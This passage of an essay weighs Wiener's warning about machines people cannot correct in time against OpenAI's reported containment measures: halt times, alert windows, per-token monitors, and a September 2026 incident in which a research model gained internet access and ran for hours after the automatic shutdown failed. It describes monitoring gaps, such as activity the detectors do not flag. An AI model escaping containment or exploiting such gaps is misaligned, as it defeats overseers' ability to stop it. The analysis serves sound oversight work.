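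Twenty-one years without a catastrophe counts against some versions of the warning more than others. Wiener's sentence concerns machines that people cannot correct in time. Most computers of the 1960s and 1970s gave their users plenty of time to notice an error and fix it, so their record is little evidence about machines that don't. If Wiener had said that people must always be sure of a machine's purpose, the record would suggest that he was exaggerating, because many programs of the period were imperfect and most of those did no great harm. Samuel also remarks that Wiener could not have foreseen how much faster and more complex computers would become. He means this as a point about their usefulness, but greater speed also makes it more likely that people cannot correct a machine in time.

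Wiener and Samuel disagreed little about the machine's will. In a line Samuel quotes from the 1952 essay, Wiener wrote that the dangers of the machine come from our own stupidities and shortcomings, not from "an independent will".

### Knowing when to give the order

AI companies now rely on interference as a matter of policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), for example, describes how the company contains its most capable models. During research, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction to halt a job, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says the company depends on such controls at this stage because present research does not yet let it count on alignment alone to prevent harm. In Wiener's terms,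 OpenAI is not quite sure of the purpose put into the machine, so it tries to avoid the condition in his warning, a machine whose operation it cannot efficiently interfere with.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the halting system, counts the 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene", so they cover only the last part of the process. Wiener's reason concerns everything before that decision. During training, as 日本時事新聞 reports, models take many actions that no person checks individually, so people depend on other software to alert them when something is wrong.

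OpenAI had given some figures for this earlier stage in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If both steps took the full time, an hour would pass before the order, and the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total. The company has since added an automatic pause for models that reach the internet, which should be quicker.

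Wiener warned about machines that act before people have the data to intervene, but an incident on 20 September 2026 shows that people can have the data, at least in outline, and still fail to interfere efficiently. When a research model gained limited internet access, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

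OpenAI's monitoring is meant to address that reason directly, with software that works at the machine's speed, as a human operator cannot. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

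The rule for serious alerts also works sensibly when staff lack information. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they should pause the activity. They do not have to understand what the model is doing or prove that it is dangerous, so missing data becomes a reason to stop. This means they will sometimes stop harmless work. The rule takes effect only after an alert, so it gives no protection against activity that the detectors do not flag.
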